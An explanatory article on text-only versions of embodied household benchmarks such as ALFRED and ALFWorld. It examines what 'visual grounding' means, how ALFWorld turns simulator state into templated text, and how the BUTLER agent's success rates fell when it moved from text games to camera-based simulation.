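# Text-only versions of embodied tasks, and whether they test visual grounding in language-model agents

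## What is an embodied task, and what does visual grounding mean?

In an embodied task, an agent moves through a place and changes it, relying on sensors for what it knows about that place. Examples include washing a mug and finding a laptop in an unfamiliar flat. The place can be real or simulated. Researchers now often give such tasks to language-model agents. At each step, a language model receives an observation, either text or an image, and chooses an action, until the task ends. A model that accepts both images and text as input is called a vision-language model.

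Several tests of language-model agents began as tasks in which the agent had a camera. Researchers then converted them to text, replacing the images with written descriptions and the movements with written commands. Readers need to know what the agent had to do in the camera version, and what it would mean for an agent to use its camera, to judge what a score on the text version shows.

### One request, step by step

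The request "put a washed apple in the kitchen fridge" comes from *ALFWorld* by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), the best-known text-only conversion. In a camera version, the agent starts with the request and one image, perhaps of a counter and some cupboards. No apple is in view, so the agent turns and gets a new image, and repeats this until an apple appears. It then walks over, picks up the apple, carries it to the sink, washes it, opens the fridge and puts it inside. A program checks the room and gives a reward of 1 if a washed apple is in the fridge and 0 if not. The success rate is the share of attempts, or episodes, that achieve the whole goal.

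*EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests in four simulated environments, models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t, the agent receives an image Iₜ that depends on the room's complete state sₜ, but never the state itself. It keeps a history hₜ = (a₀, I₁, …, aₜ₋₁, Iₜ) of its actions and images so far. A policy π(aₜ | L, hₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action, given the instruction L and the history. The reward is 1 when the state satisfies L, and the best policy has the highest expected reward at the final step.

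"Partially observable" means that the images don't show the agent the whole state. An apple in a closed cupboard is part of the state, but it doesn't appear in any image until someone opens the door, so the agent has to search for it. The agent also has to remember what it has done, because a washed apple and an unwashed one may look the same on camera.

Running thousands of episodes with a real robot would take a lot of time and materials, so most of this work happens in simulators. A simulator stores the contents of a room, computes the effect of each action and draws the camera view. Its exact internal record of the room is called the privileged state. The scoring program needs this record, but if any of it reaches the agent, the agent has information it would otherwise have had to get by looking.

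Yang and colleagues distinguish low-level actions, which a robot can execute directly, from high-level actions, which stand for a sequence of low-level ones. A low-level action might be "move forward 0.1 m", or seven numbers specifying how a robot's gripper should shift, rotate and open or close. The high-level action "find a hand towel" may involve turning, scanning the room and walking, and "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" involves at least as many steps. Papers don't always classify actions the same way. The ALFWorld paper describes the commands of its camera version, which include "move ahead" and "pick up", as low-level, while Yang and colleagues list the same benchmark under high-level actions. Both descriptions are defensible, since "pick up" leaves out the hand movements required. The distinction matters for vision because the simulator can do part of the visual work in a high-level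 command, so an agent that can issue the command "find an apple" doesn't need to locate one itself.

### ALFRED, the benchmark with the camera

ALFWorld takes its tasks from *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), an image-based benchmark with 8,055 demonstrations of household tasks in 120 simulated rooms in the AI2-THOR simulator. The tasks fall into seven types, including heating an object and putting it somewhere, cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. A planning program with full access to the simulator's internal state produced the demonstrations, which average 50 actions each. Crowd workers watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote 25,743 directives, each with a goal ("Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker") and step-by-step instructions.

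The agent gets written instructions and its own camera view. It chooses among 13 actions: five that move it or tilt its camera, seven that act on objects, and one that ends the episode. Outputting the word "apple" is not enough to act on an apple, because the agent must also mark the object's pixels in the image. The simulator then selects whichever object best matches the marked region. Some mistakes are permanent. If the task calls for a whole apple and the agent slices the only one in the room, it can no longer complete the task.

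Shridhar and colleagues trained several models on the ALFRED demonstrations. The model that did best in familiar rooms was also trained to estimate its progress through a task. It completed 4.0% of the test tasks in familiar rooms and 0.4% in new rooms. A version without the progress estimates completed 2.1% and 0.5%. The models sometimes repeated steps they had already completed, such as heating the same egg several times. Five people, given the same actions and restrictions, completed 91% of a sample of 100 tasks in new rooms.

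The ALFRED team also trained a model without images. It completed 0.0% of the tasks in familiar rooms and 0.2% in new ones, and the team concluded that the tasks need vision. For whole tasks in new rooms this evidence is weak, because the model with images completed only 0.4%. A second experiment is more convincing. The team replayed an expert demonstration up to the start of a step and let the model finish that step alone. In familiar rooms, the model with images scored about 51% on walking to the right place and 32% on picking up the right object, on a measure that also penalises detours. The model without images stayed below 2% on every kind of step. But not every step tested whether a model understood the request. A model that received no instructions still scored 87% on heating in familiar rooms, since microwaves look much alike and the procedure hardly depends on what goes inside.

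Researchers still use ALFRED, sometimes with additions. *AgentSpec* (2026) runs seven ALFRED tasks in which the agent receives camera images and a structured list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. An agent could learn from the list that an apple is nearby without using the images, so we couldn't tell from its success rate whether it had used them.

### Three things that "grounding" can mean

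The missing property is usually called grounding, but people use the word for quite different things. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) observe in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that language researchers use it for almost any link between text and something else, while cognitive scientists use it for the process by which two speakers establish what they both know. For agents with cameras, three uses need to be kept separate: words getting their meaning through contact with the world, locating a named thing in an image, and acting on what an image shows.

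The question about meaning is the oldest. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. A reader who already knows Chinese can interpret the entries, but that meaning comes from the reader and is not intrinsic to the symbol system. Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols to categories, such as "horse", that a system learns to pick out from its sensory input, and building the other symbols from those.

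Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to modern language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and they argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers and learns to predict one speaker's replies well enough to impersonate that person in small talk. When the other speaker sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can offer only vague praise, because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it cannot help.

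In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) arrange what a language system could learn from into five widening scopes: a small body of text, the internet, perception, embodiment and social life. One of their test questions is whether an orange is more like a baseball or more like a banana. Text may record that oranges and baseballs both roll, and images add something about how the objects deform, but they argue that a learner has to handle an orange and a baseball to appreciate how similar they are in texture and weight.

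In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five notions of grounding and argue that the relevant one is reference, the connection between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. They argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for this connection. In their view, some language models trained only on text can have it through the causal history that links them to the world, particularly after training on human feedback, while a model trained on images may lack it.

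A household benchmark cannot settle this dispute and does not have to, because a model might meet every condition that Coelho Mollo and Millière set for reference and still miss an apple in front of its camera.

Locating an object is a less demanding skill. In an example from Chandu and colleagues, an agent looking for a "blue sweater" must know what counts as blue and as a sweater, then find the thing that is both. ALFRED's pixel marking requires this skill. But an agent can outline the apple perfectly and then put it in the fridge unwashed, so locating an object correctly does not guarantee the right action.

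That leaves acting on what the image shows, which is what a benchmark has to measure if its scores are to count as evidence that an agent uses its camera. Visual grounding in this sense means that the agent's words and actions depend, in the right way, on what an image shows. The definition has a form that one can test: **the action changes when a relevant part of the image changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant part does.**

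### Putting the definition to work

A part of the image is relevant if changing it changes which action is correct. Suppose an agent has been asked for an apple and sees one on the left of the counter. If the apple were moved to the right, the agent should reach to the right. If it were replaced with a tomato, the agent should keep searching. Repainting the wall should not affect what the agent does. Neither should turning a red apple green, unless the request was for a red one, so relevance depends on the request as well as the image. A counterfactual edit is a change to the image that changes the correct action, with everything else held fixed.

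Either half of the definition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent that always takes the same action won't respond to irrelevant changes, and one that acts at random will often change its action when something relevant changes.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested both halves on driving videos. They took frames from before a collision and removed the object that caused the accident, an unrelated object, or a patch of background. People and models then chose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed. People changed their decision mostly when the cause of the accident was removed. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model, changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the cause was removed, 45.7% for an unrelated object and 45.8% for background. The first figure alone could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model noticed the hazard.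 Most of the other models behaved similarly, though a few were slightly more selective. All the models were small, at 1 to 7 billion parameters, so the result is better evidence that the test is useful than of what leading models can do.

Robot models can also fail when something irrelevant changes. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that moving the camera can change the actions a robot model predicts, even though the objects and the robot have not moved.

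A single edit can test both halves at once. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) showed models a road from above, then mirrored the image so that the left and right lanes switched places. A grounded driver should swap "left" and "right" but judge the danger ahead the same. Gemma 4-12B, an open model from Google, was fairly good at recognising when the car in front was close, with a balanced accuracy of 0.858 (0.5 is chance), but it correctly swapped none of its 43 decisions to steer left or right. A simple image-processing program with no language in it passed the mirror test every time, so the images were not at fault. That program has visual grounding in the acting sense, though few people would say it means anything by "left".

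In the same experiments, one model gave the same answer on only 21% of repeated calls with an identical image. It also changed its answer often when the researchers replaced the image with plain grey, but no more often than when the image stayed the same. Without that comparison, the changes would have looked like strong dependence on the image. Anyone counting changed actions therefore first needs to know how often the action changes when the input is identical.

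A model's written reasoning and its actions also need separate checks. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers removed objects from driving scenes. The models' written reasoning correctly stopped mentioning those objects, but it could still disagree with the new trajectory.

### Passing for the wrong reason

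*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces its original formulation to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Construct validity matters because a system can pass a test for reasons other than the ability the test is named after. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

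In a driving simulator, de Curtò and colleagues tested a policy that used no images and chose "slow" at every step. It travelled farther than a scripted controller that knew the true positions of the other cars (514 metres against 445) and crashed in fewer episodes (3.1% against 37.5%), though they acknowledge that the script was a weak baseline. Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model that did receive the images, chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in one of twelve episodes. Its record could be mistaken for careful driving, even though its choices were almost identical to those of the policy that used no images.

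## How does ALFWorld turn a household task into text?

ALFWorld's text version generates sentences from a simplified copy of the simulator's record of the room, not from ALFRED's camera images, so no part of the system has to recognise an object, such as an apple, in an image.

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld with matching text and visual worlds so that an agent could learn a task in text and then attempt it from camera images. The basic installation now includes only the text version, and users have to request the visual part separately. Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, call ALFWorld text-based, while Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *VIPER*, call it a 3D environment. Each description fits the version that the team used. An ALFWorld score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows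 which version the agent played.

### From a room to a list of facts

The conversion starts with the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation from 1998 for stating planning problems in a form that a program can solve. Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SCOPE* that PDDL splits a problem into two files. The domain file defines which properties and relations exist, which actions are possible, and what each action changes. The problem file describes the objects, starting state and goal of one particular case. In ALFWorld, the domain determines how the games behave, and each ALFRED scene supplies the objects and the starting facts.

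Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a player standing next to a closed microwave with a mug inside. Four facts cover the whole situation:

at(player, microwave) ⊗ in(mug, microwave) ⊗ closed(microwave) ⊗ openable(microwave)

The symbol ⊗ comes from linear logic and can be read as "and". A rule in linear logic can use up a fact, whereas a true statement in ordinary logic stays true. The command "open microwave" uses up closed(microwave), replaces it with open(microwave) and leaves the other three facts unchanged. In this example the microwave has no colour, width or handle, because no fact mentions them.

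An engine called TextWorld does the updating. *TextWorld* (2018) introduced it as a tool for building text games by hand or automatically. In these games, a player reads descriptions and types commands. ALFWorld combines the engine with Fast Downward, a general-purpose planning program that tracks the facts and applies the rules after each command.

A command works only when the facts meet its conditions. *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (2023) writes several of these conditions as code. To take an object, the agent must be carrying nothing and must have in view both the object and its receptacle, which is ALFWorld's word for anything that can hold things, from a fridge to a shelf. To clean an object, the agent must be holding it, and the receptacle must have "sink" in its name. The game determines what is "in view" from its own records, without a camera, and none of these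 conditions concerns size, angle or reach.

### From facts to sentences

After each command, the engine chooses a sentence template and fills in the names from the current facts. If the agent walks to a table, the result might be "On the table 1, you see a mug 1." If it walks to a shut fridge, it learns only that the fridge is closed. A successful "heat" command produces "You heat the egg 1 with the microwave 1." When a command fails or changes nothing, the reply is "Nothing happens."

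The text version is still partially observable because its sentences cover only some of the facts. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu et al., 2025) points out that the contents of a closed receptacle stay hidden until the agent opens it, and that a change such as heating shows up only in the reply to the command.

Templates also produce the goals. Each type of task has two wordings, such as "put a hot {obj} in {recep}" and "heat some {obj} and put it in {recep}", and the engine picks between them with equal probability. The goal uses the same nouns as the observations. If the goal mentions a "cloth", the object will appear as "cloth 1", whereas a person might have asked for a "rag". The human-written goals that Shridhar and colleagues used for evaluation contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that never occur in the templated training goals. ALFWorld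 is harder than ALFRED in one respect, because it gives the agent only the goal, without ALFRED's step-by-step instructions.

### The commands and the games

Shridhar and colleagues list nine commands for acting in the text world: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, clean, heat and cool. Two others, examine and inventory, only return information. Unlike the camera version, the text version can also supply a list of admissible actions at each step.

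The games come in six types:

| Task type | What the agent must do | Training games | Seen test games | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Find an object and put it in a given place | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | Hold an object and switch on a lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | Wash an object in a sink, then put it in place | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | Heat an object in a microwave, then put it in place | 459 | 16 | 23 |
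| Cool & Place | Cool an object in a fridge, then put it in place | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | Put two objects of the same kind in one place | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

In a sample game of the "Examine in Light" task, the agent picks up an alarm clock, walks to a desk lamp and wins as soon as it switches the lamp on, without a separate step to examine the clock.

The seen games take place in rooms from the training set. They repeat training combinations of task, object, receptacle and room, but change where the objects are, how many there are and what they look like. In the ALFWorld paper's example, training had three red pencils in a drawer and the seen game has two blue pencils on a shelf. The unseen games take place in new rooms with different furniture and layouts.

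These splits are less demanding in text than in images. The templates have no slot for colour, so blue and red pencils both appear as "pencil 1", and an unfamiliar room becomes a new list of familiar types of objects. Strange tiles or poor lighting can't confuse the agent. A good score on the unseen games shows that the agent can handle new arrangements of furniture and objects, but not that it can handle new appearances.

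The test sets are also small. One game changes an agent's success rate by about 0.7 percentage points on the whole unseen set and by nearly 6 points on the 17 unseen Pick Two games, so small differences between agents on a single task type mean very little.

ALFWorld leaves out the ALFRED tasks that involve slicing or a portable container such as a bowl. Shridhar and colleagues describe the remaining tasks as a subset to start with. Leaving out slicing makes the games more forgiving, since slicing the wrong object was one of the mistakes an ALFRED agent could not undo. The agent also doesn't have to keep track of objects inside a container it is carrying, such as a spoon in a bowl.

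Other teams don't always use this selection. Gong and colleagues include "slice" among ALFWorld's actions and quote a goal about a hot slice of tomato. Jang and colleagues use 1,304 episodes and their own split, in which "unseen" covers two entire task types and one room type, so their scores are not directly comparable with results on the standard 134 games.

### One game in two columns

One of the games that Shridhar and colleagues print is set in a bathroom and has the goal "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin". The left column below condenses the transcript, and the right column shows what a robot with a camera would have to do to make the same progress.

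| Text game | Robot with a camera |
|---|---|
| The opening text lists 17 receptacles, including six drawers and two sinks. | Turn around, recognise the furniture, tell the sinks from the bathtub, and start a map of the room. |
| "go to drawer 5": the drawer is closed. | Find a clear path, stop within reach of the drawer, and see that it is shut. |
| "open drawer 5": it contains candle 1. | Find the handle, grip it, pull while staying out of the drawer's way, look inside, and recognise a candle. |
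| "close drawer 5" | Push the drawer shut, and remember which of six similar drawers it has searched. |
| "go to countertop 1": cloth 2, soapbottle 1, cloth 1 and candle 3 are on it. | Cross the room, pick out the cloths from the other things, and see that there are two of them. |
| "take cloth 1 from countertop 1" | Choose a cloth, judge how far away it is, close the gripper on soft fabric, and check that the cloth has come up. |
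| "go to sinkbasin 1": nothing is in it. | Carry the cloth to a sink without dropping it, and see that the sink is empty. |
| "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1" | Put the cloth in the sink, find the tap, turn it on and off, and pick up the wet cloth. |
| "go to bathtubbasin 1": soapbar 1 is in it. | Find a route to the bathtub and recognise it from the new position. |
| "put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1": the agent wins. | Reach over the rim, let go, and check that the cloth has landed inside. |

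The text agent needs nine commands and uses three of them on a drawer that has no cloth in it. Even ALFRED leaves out much of the right-hand column, since its "pick up" action doesn't simulate fingers or soft fabric. ALFRED therefore removes most of the manual work from the task, and the conversion to text then removes most of the visual work.

### What the conversion does for the agent

The text most obviously helps with recognising objects, because it already gives each one its correct name. The agent never has to tell a soap bar from a sponge by appearance, and an object half hidden behind a bottle is named as clearly as one in plain sight.

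The numbers in the names also distinguish objects of the same type. In another sample game, the agent has to put two remote controls on an armchair in a room with 21 drawers and five side tables. It moves "remotecontrol 1" to the chair and later finds "remotecontrol 2" on the sofa. The number shows that this is a different remote control. A robot with a camera would see two similar black objects at different times and have to work out whether someone had moved the first one. It would also have to tell the 21 drawers apart to avoid searching the same one twice. The text agent still has to remember where it has been, but it can do so by remembering names.

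ALFWorld also puts states such as "closed" and "hot" into words. A camera could usually show that a door is closed, but text about temperature may give the agent more information than a camera would. For example, if the agent examines an egg after heating it, the reply is "This is a hot egg", which comes from the privileged state.

The text version leaves out most of the room's geometry. Replies to "go to" mention places such as "loc 9" and "loc 25", but these labels don't give distances, and crossing the room takes one command, just as moving to the next drawer does. In ALFWorld's camera version, the same command starts a route planner that turns it into moves, turns and camera tilts. Even there, the planner relies on a ready-made map that includes a good viewing position for each receptacle. Shridhar and colleagues call this map a strong assumption.

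The text version also leaves out whether an object fits in a receptacle. The ALFWorld paper gives the example of a large pot, which the text rules may allow into a microwave too small for it. Crowding doesn't matter either. *O3D* (2023), a method for turning records of earlier attempts into advice for language-model agents, includes the tip that an agent can put an object straight onto an occupied receptacle. On a real shelf, the agent would first have to find a gap.

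*O3D* also includes a tip not to open the microwave before heating something, because the "heat" command works with the door shut. In ALFRED, an agent already standing at the microwave with an egg would need seven actions: open the door, put the egg in, close the door, switch the microwave on, switch it off, open the door again and take the egg out. For each one, it has to mark the right object in the image. The text agent needs to know that microwaves heat things, but it can't fail by forgetting to close the door.

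Finally, the game detects failure for the agent. A command that meets its conditions always succeeds, so the cloth never slips from the gripper, and when a command fails, the game immediately replies "Nothing happens". A robot has to detect from its sensors that its gripper has closed on empty air. However, the game's reply does not explain the failure. Shridhar and colleagues found that their agent tended to repeat a failed command because the reply gave it no reason to choose a different one. Gong and colleagues' method worked only with messages that explained what had gone wrong, for example that a door was closed.

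Their method runs ALFWorld's conversion backwards. A language model reads the game's text and writes its own PDDL files, and Fast Downward then searches those files for a plan. o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, solved 38% of ALFWorld trials this way and 5% when it chose the actions itself. Neither approach used worked examples, and the 5% result is weak evidence about what stronger models can do. But once all this help is in place, a planner with no visual input could do much of the remaining work, given a decent list of facts. The hard parts of the text version are finding the object, keeping track of what has happened and putting the steps in the right order.

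### Other ways to produce the text

ALFWorld's templates are one way to describe a scene in text. Some alternatives also start from a simulator's record, while others start from an image, and the two kinds produce different errors.

The simplest alternative is to give the agent the simulator's data almost unchanged. VirtualHome, another household simulator, stores a scene as a graph of objects and relations, and Jang and colleagues use its entries as observations, such as "faucet inside bathroom" or "character hold bread-slice". Like ALFWorld's sentences, these entries contain no recognition errors, and they omit any colour, shape or texture that the graph has no term for. The main danger is that unfiltered data will reveal what is in a closed cupboard.

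A designer can also write the scene as a grid of numbers or characters, with one symbol for each square. The dungeon game NetHack traditionally draws its levels this way, with letters for monsters and punctuation marks for walls and floors. Unlike ALFWorld's text, a grid preserves where things are in relation to each other, but it loses their appearance and anything smaller than a square. A grid is also harder for a language model to read, because the model receives the rows as a single sequence, and two squares that touch vertically may be far apart in the input. An agent could therefore fail because it misread the layout, even though every symbol was correct. If the grid represents a real kitchen, someone or something must already have identified which squares contain a mug.

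A real robot can't get its text from a simulator, so it has to use a camera. One option is to run an object detector on the image and put the results into templates, as ALFWorld's own camera agent, BUTLER, does. The sentences look almost the same as those in the text game, but they can be wrong. The detector may miss a mug or label it a bowl, and the text gives no sign of the error. Objects outside the detector's categories never appear in the text. Numbering is also difficult, because the system has to decide whether the mug it sees now is the "mug 1" it saw from the other side of the room.

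A captioning model can mention colours and unusual objects that no template allows for, but nobody can be sure what it will mention. Aissi and colleagues' system gives a vision-language model the same prompt for every image, "Describe in detail the image", whatever the goal is. A caption of a counter may leave out a small object that the agent needs, or include an object that isn't there. Aissi and colleagues note that ALFWorld's own text contains more information than such captions, including the number of objects.

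Researchers can also ask a vision-language model for a structured list of facts instead of a paragraph. Jang and colleagues do this when they move from simulators to a real robot arm, using a vision-language model and a camera that records colour and depth to propose the objects and the relations between them. The format resembles VirtualHome's graph, except that the entries are guesses.

Zhan and colleagues argue that a list of this kind is bound to be incomplete, because an agent can learn some facts only by acting. A robot may not find out that it can't grasp an object until it tries. They compared two systems in simple VirtualHome scenes. NESYC, an earlier system that uses a classical planner, completed 90.1% of tasks in scenes that stayed the same, but averaged 56.3% when tasks depended on new object properties and conditions. SCOPE, which corrects its list of facts after failed actions,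 completed 88.2% and 87.6% respectively. SCOPE also carries lessons over from earlier tasks, so the corrections may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the drop in NESYC's score suggests that an agent can complete far fewer tasks when its list of facts no longer fits the scene. ALFWorld's text agent doesn't face this problem, because the facts behind its sentences also determine whether its commands succeed.

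With any of the camera-based methods, a failed episode has at least two possible causes. The description may have been wrong, or the agent may have made a bad decision despite a correct description. The success rate alone can't distinguish these causes, but rerunning the same agent with perfect descriptions can show how much of the failure comes from wrong descriptions.

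## What happened when ALFWorld's text-trained agent had to use a camera?

In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent, BUTLER, on household tasks in the text games, then tested it in the simulator without further training. In unseen rooms, it completed 35% of the text games. In the simulator, it completed 26% of tasks when it had perfect object detection and could teleport, and 10% when it had to use a real object detector and walk.

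The team expected training in text to teach BUTLER general knowledge that also applies in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example that an apple can be washed in a sink but not in a fridge.

BUTLER is much smaller than today's language-model agents. It used word representations from BERT, an early language model, and learned the rest from the games. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of what current agents can do. The comparison is still useful because the part of BUTLER that chose commands stayed the same while the source of its observations changed.

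### BUTLER's three parts

The first part is a text policy that takes in the goal, the opening list of receptacles and the latest observation. It also keeps a running memory and the last few distinct observations. It generates each command word by word, so a command can be ungrammatical or name an object that isn't there.

Shridhar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a reward only for finishing a task. This failed because an untrained agent almost never writes a valid command. They estimated the chance at about 7 in 10⁴⁴ for a command of ten word-pieces. They then used DAgger, a method in which the agent plays and a scripted expert supplies the right command for each situation the agent reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. During testing, BUTLER could try up to five alternative commands when one failed. Without these retries, its success rate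 on unseen text games fell from 37% to 22%. When the team also replaced DAgger with recorded expert demonstrations, the rate fell to 9%.

The second part turns images into sentences. It uses Mask R-CNN, a neural network that names the objects in an image and marks their pixels. The team trained it further on 50,000 labelled images from ALFRED's training rooms, covering 105 types of object. After "go to", "open" or "examine", a program puts the detected names into the text game's sentence templates. After any other command, the agent gets the same replies as in the text game, so it can tell whether it is holding the cloth without looking at its gripper.

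The third part is a controller, which turns each command into movements. It picks up an object by passing the simulator the pixels that the detector marked, and it walks to a place by following a route from the ready-made map, without checking the camera on the way. The map is a side channel, meaning an input, other than the intended observation, that reveals the state of the world. It lets BUTLER find the fridge without the camera, although BUTLER still needs the camera to find the apple.

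### Where the success rate fell

The table gives percentage success rates in unseen rooms. The team trained a separate agent for each task type and another on all six, so the last row is not an average of the others.

| Task type | Text game | Simulator, perfect detection and teleporting | Simulator, real detector and navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 50 | 31 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | 39 | 12 | 0 |
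| Clean & Place | 74 | 41 | 22 |
| Heat & Place | 83 | 60 | 16 |
| Cool & Place | 91 | 27 | 19 |
| Pick Two & Place | 65 | 29 | 8 |
| All tasks | 35 | 26 | 10 |

Most of the failures need no camera to explain them, since the all-tasks agent already failed 65% of the text games.

The agent lost another 9 points when it moved to the simulator with perfect detection. Recognition errors and collisions shouldn't explain the drop, because this condition removes both. Shridhar and colleagues mostly attribute it to physical limits that the text games leave out, such as a microwave being full or too small. Hidden objects may also contribute. Even a perfect detector can name only what is in the picture, so it could miss a mug behind a saucepan, whereas the text game would list the mug. The team names hidden objects as one of the differences between the two worlds but didn't measure their effect.

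Shridhar's later doctoral thesis, *Acting with Language* (2023), which has a chapter on ALFWorld, attributes this same 9-point gap partly to detector mistakes and collisions. That is hard to reconcile with the thesis's own description of the condition, in which detections are correct and the agent teleports directly. The thesis most likely merged the causes of two separate drops, since the original paper attributes detector mistakes and collisions only to the second. Neither the paper nor the thesis counts failures by cause, so the physical-limits explanation is plausible but unmeasured.

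The way the team chose its agents also affects the text column. They trained eight copies of each agent from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the text games, which favours lucky copies. On Clean & Place, the copy chosen this way scored 74%, compared with 39% when they chose by training score instead. Some of the steep drops for single task types may therefore reflect inflated text scores. This matters less for the all-tasks agent, which scored 35% under one method and 37% under the other.

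Switching to the real detector and navigator lowered the all-tasks agent's score by a further 16 points. The team attributes the drop to missed or mislabelled objects, especially in rooms that look unlike the training rooms, and to collisions on the way to a receptacle. Running the real detector with teleporting, or perfect detection with walking, would have separated the two effects, but the team reports neither. The 16 points therefore combine the effects of recognising objects and getting around, and not all of the drop is a failure of vision, because the navigator follows its map without visual input. A detector mistake can also affect the agent in two ways, by putting the wrong word in the sentence it reads and by giving the controller the wrong pixels.

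In familiar rooms, the three figures were 40%, 37% and 19%. The first drop almost disappears there, while the second is slightly larger than in unseen rooms. The drop from using the real detector and navigator is therefore the better-supported finding. Unfamiliar decor can't fully explain that drop, because the detector's training images came from the same set of rooms.

BUTLER often met some of a task's conditions without completing it. The team also scored these conditions separately, so an agent asked to put a hot potato on the countertop earned a third of the credit for putting a cold one there. On this measure, the all-tasks agent scored 20% in unseen rooms with the real detector and navigator, twice its rate for completing whole tasks.

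### Training in text or in the simulator

Shridhar et al. compared training only in the text games, training only in the simulator, and training on a mixture of 75% text and 25% simulator. Each agent got 50,000 practice episodes across all six task types.

| Training | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms | Episodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 27.1% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| Simulator only | 33.6% | 23.1% | 0.9 |
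| Mixture | 21.4% | 23.1% | 0.7 |

Training in text was about seven times faster than training in the simulator because it didn't require computing images or physics. 50,000 episodes would take a little over two hours in text and more than fifteen in the simulator. The text-trained agent did better than the simulator-trained agent in unseen rooms but worse in familiar ones. In the original paper, which compared them only on Pick & Place, the text-trained agent did better in both.

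All of these tests used teleporting and perfect detection, so none of the agents had to recognise anything, and the results aren't evidence that an agent can learn to see by reading. The experiment compares practising decisions in text with practising them in the embodied environment, and practising in text worked better for new rooms.

It is less certain why the text-trained agent did better. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that an agent learns faster when it doesn't have to deal with physical mishaps. They add that the expert fails more often in the simulator, for the same physical reasons, so the simulator-trained agent may have had a worse teacher. The scores are also the highest that each agent reached on each test set during training, so they overstate how well every agent performed. The gap in unseen rooms is about 15 games out of 134.

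### Agents that received images, or nothing

BUTLER's detector reduces each image to a short list of names. The team also tried giving the agent a numerical summary of the whole image instead of sentences. One version used features from ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and the other used features from BUTLER's own detector. Both kept BUTLER's commands and controller.

In unseen rooms, the ResNet-18 agent completed 6.0% of the tasks and the detector-feature agent 4.5%, compared with 10.1% for BUTLER. In familiar rooms, the rates were 10.0%, 11.4% and 18.8%, respectively. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that agents working from image features overfit to their training rooms, and that text generalizes better to new rooms.

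The detector-feature agent is the more informative of the two because it used the same network as BUTLER. Its features presumably contained information about the objects, but the agent had to learn how to use it, whereas BUTLER was given the objects' names. Sentences were therefore a good format for a small agent with limited training, though not necessarily the best for every agent, and in unseen rooms the advantage was only six to eight games. *RoboAgent* (2026), which tested a much newer vision-language agent on both versions, also reports that the text version was easier, so better models have not eliminated the gap. It attributes the gap partly to the difficulty of recognising objects.

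Another agent, used as a blind baseline, received neither images nor text about the room and completed 0.0% of the tasks in both sets of rooms. This result rules out success by memorising one sequence of commands. It doesn't measure how much BUTLER relied on its camera, because the blind agent lost all its other information too. A more revealing baseline would have removed only the names of the detected objects and kept the list of receptacles and the "Nothing happens" messages. That agent could still search the likely places and guess, so its score would show how many tasks can be completed that way.

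### Human wording and ready-made commands

All the results so far used goals written from templates. When the team gave BUTLER goals written by people, its success rate fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3%, or about four games in 134, in unseen rooms. This drop is easier to interpret than the others because only the wording changed, so the wording caused it. The detector, the navigator and the tasks stayed the same.

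In training, BUTLER had never needed to work out that a "rag" in the goal was the "cloth 1" in the room. The agent trained only on Clean & Place scored 22% in unseen rooms whether goals were worded as in training or differently, while the Pick Two agent's score fell from 8% to zero when the wording changed.

The team first trained agents to choose from a list of commands that the game supplied, called an admissible-action list, but these agents did worse. In an appendix, Shridhar and colleagues report that the agents quickly overfitted to the training games and didn't learn what objects are for or what has to happen before an action is possible. The agents had no success in the simulator.

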